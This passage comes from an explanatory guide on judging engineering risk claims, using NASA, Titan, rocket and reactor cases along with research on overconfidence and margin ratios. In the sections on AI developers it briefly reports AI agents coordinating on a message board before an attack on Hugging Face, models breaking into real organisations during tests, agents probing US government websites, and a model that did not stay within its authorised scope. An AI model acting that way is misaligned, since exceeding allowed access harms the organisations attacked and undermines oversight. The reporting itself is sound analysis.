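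The same thing happened with the foam on the Shuttle's fuel tank. The original requirements did not allow debris from the tank to hit the orbiter, yet debris hit it on the first flight in 1981. After Columbia was lost in 2003, investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights they had pictures of. NASA had come to treat the damage mainly as a repair job between flights. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. It came from the same area of the tank as the piece that later fatally damaged Columbia. Managers asked for a study but kept flying, and the study was not due until after Columbia's next launch. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers who wanted pictures of its wing could not get managers to approve them.

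The Shuttle flew with thousands of waivers, and almost none of the problems they covered destroyed anything, so its two accidents don't show that a project should stop for every unexplained anomaly. Vaughan, like the bridge historians, started from an accident and worked backwards, so we can't learn from her study how often an accepted anomaly leads to a disaster. An assessor can pick out the dangerous anomalies by asking two questions, which would have identified both the O-rings and the foam: whether the team could explain why the anomaly happened, and whether it had a physical reason, beyond the survival of earlier flights, to think the next occurrence would be no worse.

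Precursors can also appear too late to help much. For *Unknown Unknowns in Innovative Projects* (2017), Russo, Sbragia and Yu interviewed people from 16 projects in Brazil about 35 events that nobody had foreseen. Managers often noticed early signs, but most of these were the first symptoms of a problem that had already begun. The sample was small and partly a convenience sample, and the interviewees already knew how each event had turned out, which may have made the signs seem clearer than they were. Even so, the result suggests that a team should also ask how much time a warning will leave it to respond.

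### The Titan submersible after dive 80

OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in Titan, a carbon-fibre submersible that imploded in June 2023. Its hull carried acoustic sensors, which listened for sounds of damage, and strain gauges, which measured how much the hull deformed under pressure. GeekWire reports that OceanGate hoped this system would give advance warning. Unlike the Shuttle's engineers, OceanGate therefore had a device built specifically to detect precursors.

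In July 2022, people on board the Titan submersible heard a loud bang at the end of dive 80. The hull's strain readings also shifted, a change the US Coast Guard (2025) report covers in its own section. A sound hull should deform by about the same amount at a given depth on every dive, so a lasting shift is a sign that the hull has changed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that layers of the carbon fibre had probably begun to separate. According to Fox News' *US Coast Guard releases underwater video footage of Titan submersible wreckage*, the board found that the hull suffered further damage of unknown origin after dive 82 and kept weakening until it failed on dive 88, killing all five people on board.

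OceanGate did little about these warnings. The Jerusalem Post's account of the Coast Guard's findings reports that the company never cut short a dive because of an alert from the monitoring system and did no preventive maintenance before the last expedition. It also left the submersible outdoors through a Canadian winter, and changes in temperature weakened the hull. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) lists the company's faulty analysis of the sensor data among the main safety issues, because it left OceanGate unaware that the hull was damaged and that Titan needed to be withdrawn from service at once. Cruising World's *Coast Guard* adds that data from earlier missions went unanalysed before the fatal dive.

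NASA's engineers, by contrast, measured the O-ring erosion, argued about it and wrote down why they accepted it. According to the findings on Titan, the company collected the evidence but could not interpret it. In *NTSB Report on the Titan Loss* (2025), the safety researcher Peter Ladkin calls the board's report damning and mentions the company's poor understanding of its own monitoring data. Counting kinds of anomaly would not have helped either, because the bang would have been one line in a log that also included, for example, a thruster failure at depth in the same year.

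Before relying on a monitoring system, an assessor should ask for the reading at which the team will stop, written down in advance, and for evidence that this reading comes early enough. For a new type of hull, getting that evidence would probably require loading test hulls until they fail. Without it, nobody can tell how many dives, if any, a hull has left after a bang like the one on Titan, which made only eight more dives.

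### The heat shield of Artemis I

NASA handled a later surprise differently. In December 2022 its Orion capsule returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon. The capsule's heat shield is made of Avcoat, a material designed to char and wear away gradually during reentry. Inspectors found that charred material had broken away in chunks from more than a hundred places.

The capsule had landed safely, and NASA said the temperature inside would have been comfortable for a crew. The agency still spent about two years looking for the cause of the damage, though managers could have argued, as they had about the O-rings, that it was well within what the shield could survive. NASA took samples from the shield, tested the material in heated gas on the ground, and brought in an independent team to review the results.

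In December 2024 NASA announced that trapped gas had cracked Orion's Avcoat heat shield. Avcoat produces gas when heated, and the gas normally escapes through the porous charred layer. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen again and then made its final descent. Between the two dips, the heating was too weak to form much char but strong enough to keep producing gas, so pressure built up until the material cracked. Tests before the flight had missed this because they heated the material more strongly, which formed enough char for the gas to escape. The finding also explained why the few areas where the Avcoat was already porous had not cracked, which investigators had not set out to explain.

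NASA decided to keep the same kind of shield for Artemis II, the first flight with a crew, and to change the capsule's path through the atmosphere so that it spent less time under the conditions that had caused the cracking. This still meant accepting a departure from the original design. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had worked on heat shields, argued publicly that NASA did not understand the problem well enough to fly people. A safe landing can't settle that argument, because a single success is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent. The better evidence is that NASA could reproduce the cracking on the ground and say which conditions would cause it, whereas nobody had as good an explanation of the O-ring damage before Challenger.

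### Records kept by AI developers and by other projects

A developer testing an AI system could apply the Good-Turing estimate to its log of unexpected behaviour, but several of the errors in the table would affect the result. Much of the log would describe models since replaced. An agent that tries another route when blocked is similar to a fuzzer that learns, so the estimate would be too low. When agents share what they discover, hundreds of log entries may have a single cause, which could make the count too high or too low depending on how staff file them. A developer should probably keep a separate log for each version of a model and group the entries by cause. Even then, the estimate is best for comparing one month's testing with the next.

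AI developers also need to pass precursors on to people who can act on them. OpenAI failed to do this with the agents' message board that its staff had seen before the attack on Hugging Face. That board was the most important precursor in the log, yet by the Good-Turing count a second one would have been a familiar kind of anomaly and so no cause for concern.

The most useful record often belongs to someone else. Barth and colleagues studied eight accidents and near-disasters from the early flights and tests of crewed spacecraft. In six of them, people had not shared, found or heeded existing lessons from their own programme or a related industry. In 1966, for instance, an electrical fire broke out in the pure oxygen inside a test rig for the Apollo capsule. The report was classified, so staff without clearance could not read it. In January 1967, a fire in pure oxygen at more than three times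 the pressure killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a launch-pad rehearsal.

We can't be sure that reading the report would have saved them, since the two tests differed and the people who did have clearance also failed to prevent the second fire. But an assessor can easily check whether a team has looked for such records by asking which accidents and near misses on similar projects it has studied, and what it changed as a result. Where competitors run similar tests on similar systems, as AI developers do, the others can learn from a surprise at one company only if that company discloses it soon enough and in enough detail for them to check their own tests.

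## Checking the team's confidence and the pressures on it

A team may be confident because it has good evidence, because nobody has thought of the problem, or because the people who have thought of it can't get others to listen. The first kind of confidence is useful to an assessor, but all three look much the same from outside.

Apollo 1 is an example of the second kind. NASA had not classed the launch-pad rehearsal in which three astronauts died as hazardous. *Risk Acceptance Personality Paradigm*, by Massie and Morris, reprints Senate committee testimony in which the astronaut Frank Borman said he did not believe anyone in the test organisation or the programme office had considered it hazardous. NASA had studied fire in flight at length, but the crew's main remedy was to open the cabin to the vacuum of space, which is no use on the ground. Challenger is an example of the third kind, since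 engineers objected the night before the launch. An assessor therefore has to check separately whether the confidence rests on evidence and whether someone with bad news can be heard.

### The fault-tree experiment

People are poor at noticing what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with a tree diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The psychologists asked students to estimate how many of 100 failures to start belonged to each branch. Some students saw the full tree, and others saw one with three branches removed.

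Students who saw the full tree gave the starting system, ignition and mischief a combined 39 per cent, and "other" 7.8 per cent. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have given "other" about 46.8 per cent, but they gave it 14 per cent. The table uses figures from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Its last column shows how much of the missing branches' probability people moved to "other".

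| Who saw the cut tree | Branches removed | "Other" should have been | "Other" was | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the cuts as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41 per cent of the missing probability to "other", while students with the same tree moved 16 per cent. But each group had few mechanics, and even they gave "other" less than half of what it should have had. A second study replicated the effect and also found that people who saw a cut tree thought the car less likely to fail at all. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence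 in Judgment* reports later experiments in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: that missing causes don't come to mind, that people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and that they trust the tree because its source seems credible. If trust is part of the answer, the students could reasonably assume that whoever drew the diagram had not hidden the ignition system from them. People who read a project's risk register make the same assumption with less justification, because its compilers don't know what they left out. A small number on the "everything else" line is therefore weak evidence that the list is nearly complete if the person who wrote the number was looking at the list.

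### When an expert's confidence deserves trust

Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and what odds they would give on being right. People who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right 73 per cent of the time. When they gave odds of a million to one, they were right 90 per cent of the time, which justifies odds of only 9 to 1.

Engineers have been overconfident too, not just lay people. In 1976 Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer also gave a range that he thought had an even chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges contained it. If each range had really had an even chance, and the ranges had been independent, all seven would have missed about once in 128 tries. They weren't fully independent, because the engineers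 were all judging the same embankment and something odd about its clay could have misled them all.

Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, reviewed the psychology of expert judgement to find out when such confidence deserves trust. People seem to acquire reliable intuition only if they have seen many comparable cases, had information at the time that bore on the outcome, and learned how those cases turned out. A mechanic who diagnoses several cars a day meets these conditions, but an engineer who says that a new control system will fail less than once in a billion hours doesn't, because the engineer can't have watched similar systems long enough to confirm such a rate.

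Strigini notes that when a system has to be extremely reliable, an expert who says it won't be is more believable than one who says it will, since the first has probably seen systems fail to reach such a target. Experts are also better at spotting a flaw than at estimating the probability of a rare event. Strigini acknowledges that his sources lean towards the pessimistic side of a divided field. He suggests checking whether a confident expert has been right often enough for the record to be statistically meaningful. Failing that, the expert should be able to explain the reasoning so that somebody else can check it.

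### A factor of a thousand

While investigating the Challenger accident, Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers' estimate were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day and expected to lose only one about every 274 years.

In his memoirs, Feynman describes a simple way to expose such a gap. He asked three engineers and their manager each to write down the chance that a main engine failure would keep a flight from finishing. The engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200, 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that he could not quantify it and, when pressed, said 1 in 100,000.

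Feynman informally polled only a few people, and he did so after the accident, which may have made the engineers more pessimistic. But the Shuttle's record supports them. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one every 68 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more in that many flights would have been about one in a million.

Hackaday's *Books You Should Read* (2017) takes the gap as a sign that managers and engineers were barely communicating. NASA also made little use of risk analysis, which would have forced them to compare numbers. "Statistics don't count for anything," its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, told IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989). This attitude went back to the Apollo programme, when risk analysts predicted many deaths and NASA stopped the analyses. After the Moon landings succeeded, it seemed that the analysts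 had been too pessimistic and that good engineering was enough.

An assessor can repeat Feynman's exercise in an afternoon by asking people at several levels to estimate the same probability, separately and in writing. If their answers differ by a factor of a thousand, the assessor knows, even before finding out who is right, that some of them lack information that others have.

### What a run of successes proves

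NASA declared the Shuttle "fully operational" after only four launches, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*. By the calculation used earlier for clean tests, four successes don't rule out a failure rate as high as 53 per cent. The Shuttle had completed 24 flights before Challenger exploded, and even 24 successes don't rule out a rate of 12 per cent.

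The 24 flights also did very little to settle the dispute between managers and engineers. Each safe landing must have felt like a confirmation, but both sides' estimates made it likely. If the chance of loss on each flight was 1 in 100,000, as the managers believed, 24 successes in a row were almost certain. If it was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 successes was 0.99²⁴, or about 79 per cent. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should have ended up only 56 per cent sure of the managers' figure.

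Success can also change the system. Starbuck and Milliken (1988) argue in *Challenger* that repeated success and gradual familiarity make decision-makers more confident about the next attempt. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, then adjust the design and procedures based on experience. Starbuck and Milliken say this "fine-tuning" lowers the chance of success and continues until something serious fails.

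Suppose a team starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure on each job. After every ten successful jobs, it cuts something that seems unnecessary, such as an inspection or a spare part, and each cut doubles the chance of failure. About 86 per cent of such teams would complete 40 jobs without a failure. They would then have their best record yet, but all 40 successes would have come from safer versions of the work, and after another cut their next job would be 16 times as risky as their first.

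Trimming is sometimes reasonable, because early designs often carry more margin than they need and keeping all of it would make bridges very expensive. Starbuck and Milliken's claim that fine-tuning goes on until a serious failure is also hard to test, since if a team has trimmed for decades without one, someone can always say the failure is still to come. But the team needs to know how much margin is left. Loading samples until they break gives a rope maker some confidence in thinning the rope, but a lack of customer complaints doesn't.

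A run of successes is good evidence if it is long enough to test the failure rate the team claims, the design and conditions stayed the same throughout, and any near failure would have been noticed. The last condition is the easiest to overlook. NASA counted Shuttle flights with eroded O-rings as successes because they landed, and even came to treat them as reasons to fly again, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

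### What a deadline does

People in a hurry make more mistakes and have less time to catch them. Human-reliability analysis estimates how often people will get a task wrong, and some of its methods quantify the effect of time pressure. CREAM, which the psychologist Erik Hollnagel published in 1998, multiplies the chance of an error by five when the available time is continuously inadequate. If a procedure has 100 steps and a worker gets each one wrong 1 time in 1,000, the chance of at least one error is about 10 per cent. If each error becomes five times as likely, that chance rises to about 39 per cent.

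The factor is an expert's judgement, not a figure derived from counting errors on hurried and unhurried projects. An older method, HEART, allows a factor of up to 11 when there is too little time to detect and correct errors. An assessor can conclude from these methods that specialists think lack of time has a large effect, but shouldn't use the factor in a calculation as if someone had measured it.

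Investigations show how schedule pressure can contribute to accidents. Barth and colleagues found 180 causes behind the eight spaceflight mishaps they studied, between 8 and 34 for each. Poor control of the schedule contributed to five of the eight, mostly because the schedule was too optimistic. The Apollo 1 capsule, for instance, arrived at the launch site with too much unfinished work. In March 1981, before the first Shuttle flight, technicians entered a compartment full of nitrogen and three died. Because of schedule pressure, workers regularly did minor jobs during hazardous operations, and two schedules had conflicting information about whether there was a hazard. Time pressure can also affect regulators. SpaceShipTwo broke up in 2014, killing one of its pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration had 120 days to review its permit application, and this limit interfered with a thorough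 evaluation.

Schedule pressure contributed to five of the eight mishaps, but the study includes no successful missions for comparison. Apollo 11, for example, succeeded under a famous deadline. Inadequate technical controls, such as weak hazard analyses and readiness reviews, contributed to all eight mishaps, so schedule pressure may do most of its harm where these controls are already weak.

Marais explains why the pressure tends to override safety. A delay costs money now, while a safety measure prevents an accident perhaps years later, and nobody can see the accident that didn't happen. Managers can usually skip a check without any visible result. She says an organisation that has just had an accident worries about launching when it shouldn't. As missed opportunities pile up, it starts to worry about failing to launch when it could, until the next accident. Before Columbia was lost, NASA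 employees received a screensaver that counted down to the launch of a part of the International Space Station. The missed opportunities are real, though. Because of one delay, NASA missed the chance to study Halley's comet in 1986, and the comet returns only about every 76 years.

### Who has to prove what

Marais describes a shift in NASA's culture from "prove it's safe" to "prove it's not safe". The difference matters most when the evidence is thin, as it usually is for an unexpected failure, because a lack of data that would stop a launch under the first rule lets it go ahead under the second.

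According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Thiokol's engineers did not have enough data the night before Challenger's last flight to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe. During a break in the discussion, a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and he changed his recommendation. Seventeen years later, one of the central questions in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) was why managers had decided that the foam strike was no threat, despite their engineers' concerns. The astronaut Sally Ride, who served on both the board and the Challenger commission, heard "echoes" of Challenger.

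Hierarchy can also stop bad news without anybody overruling anyone. Suppose a warning has to pass through five levels of management, and at each level there is a one-in-five chance that the manager holds it back, thinking the problem is minor or hoping to fix it first. The warning then reaches the top only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A second route to the top, such as a safety office that doesn't report to the project manager, helps considerably if it is really separate. High-reliability organisations avoid some of the problem by letting people on the spot stop the work themselves.

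### Mars Climate Orbiter

Responsibility can also fall between two groups of equals, as it did on Mars Climate Orbiter. Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft, and navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked out its path. The spacecraft occasionally fired small thrusters to help control its orientation, and each firing pushed it slightly off course. Lockheed Martin's software gave the size of these pushes in pound-seconds, but the specification called for newton-seconds, and the navigators' software treated the figures as newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators counted each push at less than a quarter of its true size. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, and the small errors added up over the nine-month flight.

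According to NASA's investigation board, the navigators couldn't use the thruster files for the first four months because of formatting errors, so they relied on emailed notices of when the thrusters had fired. Within about a week of getting usable files in April 1999, they noticed that the files seemed to understate the thrusters' pushes.

The navigators left the discrepancy unresolved for several reasons. The pushes acted mostly at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth, where radio tracking measures motion poorly, so the evidence was ambiguous. The team was understaffed and had other Mars missions to look after. It had joined the project late and didn't know this spacecraft well. Above all, the navigators pursued the discrepancy by email instead of using the formal system for reporting anomalies, which would have kept the question open until somebody answered it. The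 board wrote that this helped the problem slip through the cracks.

The last chance came in September. The navigators had aimed for the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars. In the final week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and in the last day to 110. The spacecraft could survive down to about 80. The team had discussed one more course correction but had not prepared the procedures, and did not carry it out. The spacecraft came within about 57 kilometres of the surface, and NASA never heard from it again.

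An assessor can look for the same weakness by choosing a number that one organisation passes to another and asking both who checks it. If each names the other, nobody is checking it. Adding a second checker doesn't always help, because each may relax when the other is there. One inspector who catches 90 per cent of errors misses 10 per cent, but two who each catch only 60 per cent together miss 16 per cent.

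Barth and colleagues report a related problem with the space station Skylab. Nobody was in charge of its meteoroid shield as a whole, although the shield involved structures, airflow, testing and assembly. The shield tore off during launch in 1973, after six years of reviews by people the investigators considered competent.

### AI developers and their own limits

AI developers work under heavy commercial pressure, and some have published rules about when they would stop. Their recent decisions point in both directions.

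In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which says what safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The old rule depended only on Anthropic's own safeguards, whereas the new one also depends on how close its rivals are. Competition is therefore now a reason for not applying the rule, even though it is the pressure such a rule most needs to withstand. A defender of the change can argue that if the more careful company stops alone, the less careful ones will take the lead.

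OpenAI made the opposite decision in September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is better evidence than a policy document because giving up a release is expensive. It also suggests that bad news was reaching people who could act on it, which had not happened in May when staff saw the agents' message board. But by September the attack on Hugging Face had already happened and investigators were watching OpenAI, so the decision doesn't show what the company would do under less pressure.

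Later events narrow the contrast between the two companies. Anthropic did pause some work after dropping its pledge. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, after its models broke into real organisations during badly configured tests. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI also paused training of its latest models that month, after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites.

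On 29 September both companies and four others signed an agreement with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit describes as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Since February, one pledge has ended and several new ones have appeared, and it is too early to know whether the new ones will last longer. An assessor would want to know what outside evaluators may see, whether they may publish it without the company's permission, and whether the company must stop anything when they object.

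### Signs an assessor can look for

A project's documents can contain signs that the team is overconfident or afraid of its managers, which people are unlikely to tell an assessor directly. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded dissent | Minutes of design and readiness reviews | The decisions were easy, or people settled their disagreements before the meeting |
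| A fixed date with a movable test plan | The first test plan beside the current one | The team found that some tests duplicated others |
| A risk register that never grows | The dates on which entries were added | The project is old and its design has stopped changing |

To follow up the first sign, an assessor can ask the team for the last decision it changed because somebody objected. A healthy team will usually have an example from the past few months. If the team has none, the assessor can't tell from that alone whether it silences people or whether nobody has seen the danger, as happened before the Apollo 1 fire. Either is a reason to bring in someone from outside.

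The second sign is easier to check because you can compare dates. Suppose a project planned 12 weeks of testing before a June launch. Design work ran eight weeks late, but the launch date didn't move, so only four weeks remain for testing. The team may say that the missing tests were redundant. It may be right if it concluded this before the delay, but if it did so afterwards, the schedule was probably the reason.

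The number of new entries in a risk register matters more than the total. A team that closes five risks and adds five is still looking for risks, even though its list stays the same length. If every entry dates from the first month, the team treated the register as a form to fill in. Barth and colleagues quote an Aerospace Corporation study as finding that the risks teams identify rarely happen and the ones that happen were rarely identified. Listed risks may rarely happen because teams often fix them, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean that registers are useless.

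A manager who knows that an assessor counts objections and new entries can arrange for some of each, but will find it harder to control what people say in private. Barth and colleagues suggest that engineers ask themselves whether they are "being asked to prove it is unsafe instead of proving that it is safe". An assessor can ask the people who run the tests the same question, one at a time and without their managers present.

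## Estimating how much risk the official figure leaves out

If a project shows several of these conditions, its official risk figure is probably too low, and an assessor will want to know by how much. Engineers add a reserve to estimates of cost, time and weight because these usually turn out too low. Benjamin and colleagues list four large NASA programmes that cost, or were expected to cost, between 3 and 4.6 times their first estimates. But the space and nuclear industries have traditionally compared a calculated probability of loss with the permitted limit without adding a reserve. One reason may be that people can't see an error in a probability the way they can see overspending in the accounts.

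Benjamin and colleagues propose a reserve for risk as well, and NASA (2014) included the method in its system safety handbook. They express the reserve as a margin ratio, which is the probability of loss from unknown and underappreciated risks divided by the probability of loss from known risks. If the probability of loss from known risks is 1 in 200 and the margin ratio is 4, the unknown and underappreciated risks add 4 in 200, for a total of 5 in 200, or 1 in 40.

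### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

The Shuttle provides the most detailed evidence. After the Columbia accident, NASA built a full risk model of the Shuttle, and analysts later used it to calculate what the risk had been at each launch. They put the chance of losing the crew on the first flight, in 1981, at about 1 in 12. In 1982 a consulting firm had relied on engineering judgement and estimated the risk at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later another firm, which relied more on data, estimated it at about 1 in 35.

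Benjamin and colleagues then estimated what a full assessment would have shown if neither accident had happened. They lowered the model's figures for booster failure and for debris hitting the orbiter, the two dangers the accidents had revealed. The real risk was about five times the resulting estimate just before flight 25, Challenger's last (a margin ratio of 4), and about three times the estimate by flight 87.

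The two lowered figures use current estimates, which reflect the repairs made after the accidents. The ratios therefore depend on the assumption that an analyst in 1981 would have thought the boosters and the foam about as safe as they later became. If the analyst had been more worried, the ratios would be smaller.

The Shuttle's risk also rose and fell over time. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40 per cent. Then NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, more debris began to hit the orbiter, and the total risk rose by about 80 per cent. The changes after Columbia cut it by about 35 per cent.

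### Rockets and reactors

In the launch records from 1957 to 1999, rockets failed about four times as often on their first five flights as on all flights. That difference is not a margin ratio, because part of it came from builders reducing risks they already knew about. Benjamin and colleagues tried to separate that part from the rest for three rocket families.

| Rocket family | Failures in first five flights | Failures to 1999 | Initial total risk divided by initial known risk |
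|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya (Soviet, 1957) | 3 | 88 of 1,573 | About 10 |
| Atlas (American, 1958) | 3 | 39 of 297 | About 3 |
| Delta (American, 1960) | 1 | 14 of 271 | About 1 |

Soviet engineers developed Soyuz under extreme time pressure. The builders of Delta started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed on 5 of its 10 launches in its first year, and its failures had already revealed most of the unexpected problems.

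To estimate each rocket's initial risk, they counted how many launches it took to produce ten failures. Atlas took 19, a failure rate of 53 per cent. The known share was harder to estimate because nobody had made a risk assessment for most of these rockets. They seem to have extended the slowly falling failure rate of later years back to the first flight and treated the result as the known risk. With this method, a flaw that persisted for years counts as known even if nobody had listed it, and a flaw that engineers knew about but fixed quickly counts as unexpected.

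The evidence from reactors is thinner. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for a combined 15,080 years. Nuclear fuel had melted in three accidents, or about one for every 5,000 years of reactor operation. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had predicted one in every 20,000, so the observed rate was about four times the prediction. But if the prediction had been right, there would still have been about a 4 per cent chance of three or more accidents. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate could be anywhere from slightly below the prediction to nearly twelve times it. The prediction was also for American reactors, and only one of the three accidents happened in the United States.

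### How quickly hidden risk falls

Engineers call the improvement of a system with use reliability growth. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a curve to the early flights of Soyuz, Atlas, Delta and the Shuttle. The starting levels differ, but in each case the chance of loss after x flights is roughly

starting level × e^(−0.018x).

The chance of loss halves after about 39 flights (when 0.018x equals ln 2, or 0.693) and falls to about a tenth of its starting level after 125. A rocket that flies four times a year would need about ten years to halve its risk, while one that flies every week would need nine months.

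The four curves are similar, they suggest, because each programme tried to remove the cause of every unexpected failure. A team that merely restarts after a failure can't expect the same improvement. Dezfuli, one of the co-authors, later warned with Youngblood in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* (2019) that every modification can introduce new ways of failing, as the change to the Shuttle's foam did. They call the idea that a system will eventually become as safe as its risk assessment says "a hope, rather than an insight". In their view, the assessment gives a rough upper limit on how reliable the mature system can be.

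They also write that growth curves only weakly predict the risk of a first flight. For a new launch system, they expect a real chance of at least one failure in the first several flights, unless the system is unlike past ones.

### The table of margin ratios

Benjamin and colleagues turned these results into guidelines. The table lists them in shortened form, and its last column gives the total risk for a project whose known risks add up to 1 in 200.

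| Margin ratio | Conditions | Case behind it | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with evidence that the risk has levelled off | All four launch systems after 125 flights | 1 in 200 |
| About 1 | At most mild time pressure, safety ahead of cost, inclusive managers, nothing significantly new in technology or scale, no tight coupling | Delta | 1 in 100 |
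| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least equal to safety, fairly hierarchical managers | Atlas | 1 in 67 |
| About 2 | Significant time pressure and a new, scaled-up or tightly coupled design, but safety ahead of cost and inclusive managers | The Shuttle, if it had had the post-Columbia improvements from the start | 1 in 67 |
| About 4 | The same pressure and kind of design, with cost or schedule at least equal to safety and fairly hierarchical managers | The Shuttle as it flew | 1 in 40 |
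| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, very hierarchical managers, new technology or scaling well beyond experience | Soyuz | 1 in 20 |

The total risk is the known risk multiplied by one plus the ratio of unknown to known risk. If the known risk is 1 in 200 and the ratio is 2, the total is 3 × 1/200, or about 1 in 67.

*The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) sets a limit on total known risk by subtracting the reserve from the highest risk NASA will tolerate. If NASA would accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew and the margin ratio (reserve to known risk) is 4, the known risks may total at most 1 in 500. A team that can't meet that limit can improve the design or change the conditions so that a smaller ratio applies.

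### Weaknesses of the table

Most of the table rests on four launch systems, and one row describes a hypothetical Shuttle. Benjamin and colleagues matched the conditions to the ratios after the outcomes were known, and with so few cases, they can't tell which condition matters most. Soyuz had the greatest time pressure, but it also flew first, in 1957, when almost nobody knew how to build such a rocket. Either might explain its high ratio. Another list of conditions might have fitted the four systems equally well.

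The paper also contradicts itself in places. The text says that Delta's initial risk was about equal to its known risk, which makes the margin ratio roughly 0, but the table lists a ratio of about 1. For a project with a known risk of 1 in 200, a ratio of 0 means an initial risk of 1 in 200, while a ratio of 1 means 1 in 100. One sentence says that Atlas, which was built from scratch, was at first more reliable than Delta. This is probably a mistake, since the paper's graphs and the argument of the surrounding paragraph both indicate the opposite.

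The row for Atlas has a similar problem. As printed, it describes a project with moderate time pressure and hierarchical managers "but" with significantly new technology. The "but" suggests that a "not" is missing, so an assessor whose project has a new design and moderate time pressure can't be sure that this row applies.

The paper says its guidelines are not meant for every application and recommends using other data when those data suit the project better. The table is less useful for choosing between 2 and 4 than as a reminder that official figures for new systems have often been too low by a factor of two to ten.

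### First flights since 1990

The four launch systems are old, so newer rockets offer a partial check. Seradata's *maiden flights are becoming more reliable* reports that half of first flights and 30 per cent of second flights of new rockets since 1990 had failed. It took the lower failure rate since 2000, 3 of 10 first flights, as a sign of improvement. That may have been luck, because even with a true failure rate of 50 per cent, ten flights would produce three or fewer failures about 17 per cent of the time. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* later used the same database to put the failure rate of first flights at 45 per cent.

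Older counts are similar. After SpaceX lost its first Falcon 1 in 2006, The Space Review counted the first orbital attempts of rocket families and found 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures. Another article in the same publication reasonably objected to judging modern rockets by the earliest ones, whose builders had almost nobody to learn from. That objection doesn't apply to Seradata's figures, which start in 1990.

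Launches overall have become very reliable. Of 329 orbital attempts in 2025, 321 reached orbit, a failure rate of 2.4 per cent, according to Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*. New rockets now seem to compare even worse with the average than they did in the records up to 1999, partly because experienced rockets make so many of the flights. Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* lists 259 orbital attempts worldwide in 2024, and SpaceX alone flew 134 Falcon missions that year, according to Payload's *q1 2025 global orbital launch attempts by country* (2025).

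If a new rocket's official chance of loss is 1 in 59, as in the invented example at the start, an assessor should trust the record of first flights more than that figure. This record is a base rate, meaning how often comparable projects have failed. Because it includes both known and unexpected failures, an assessor can use it to estimate the total risk directly, without a margin ratio. Some first flights do go well. Payload calls the first launch of Blue Origin's New Glenn, in January 2025, near-flawless, although the company failed to land the booster.

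### Four times what?

A margin ratio is useless without a sound estimate of the known risk. Benjamin and colleagues say their ratios apply only if that estimate agrees with full risk assessments of similar systems that have long been in use. For the Shuttle, multiplying the consulting firm's 1982 figures by five gives between 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000, still far below the 1 in 12 that analysts later calculated. The same factor turns the 1983 estimate of 1 in 35 into 1 in 7, which is too high but much closer.

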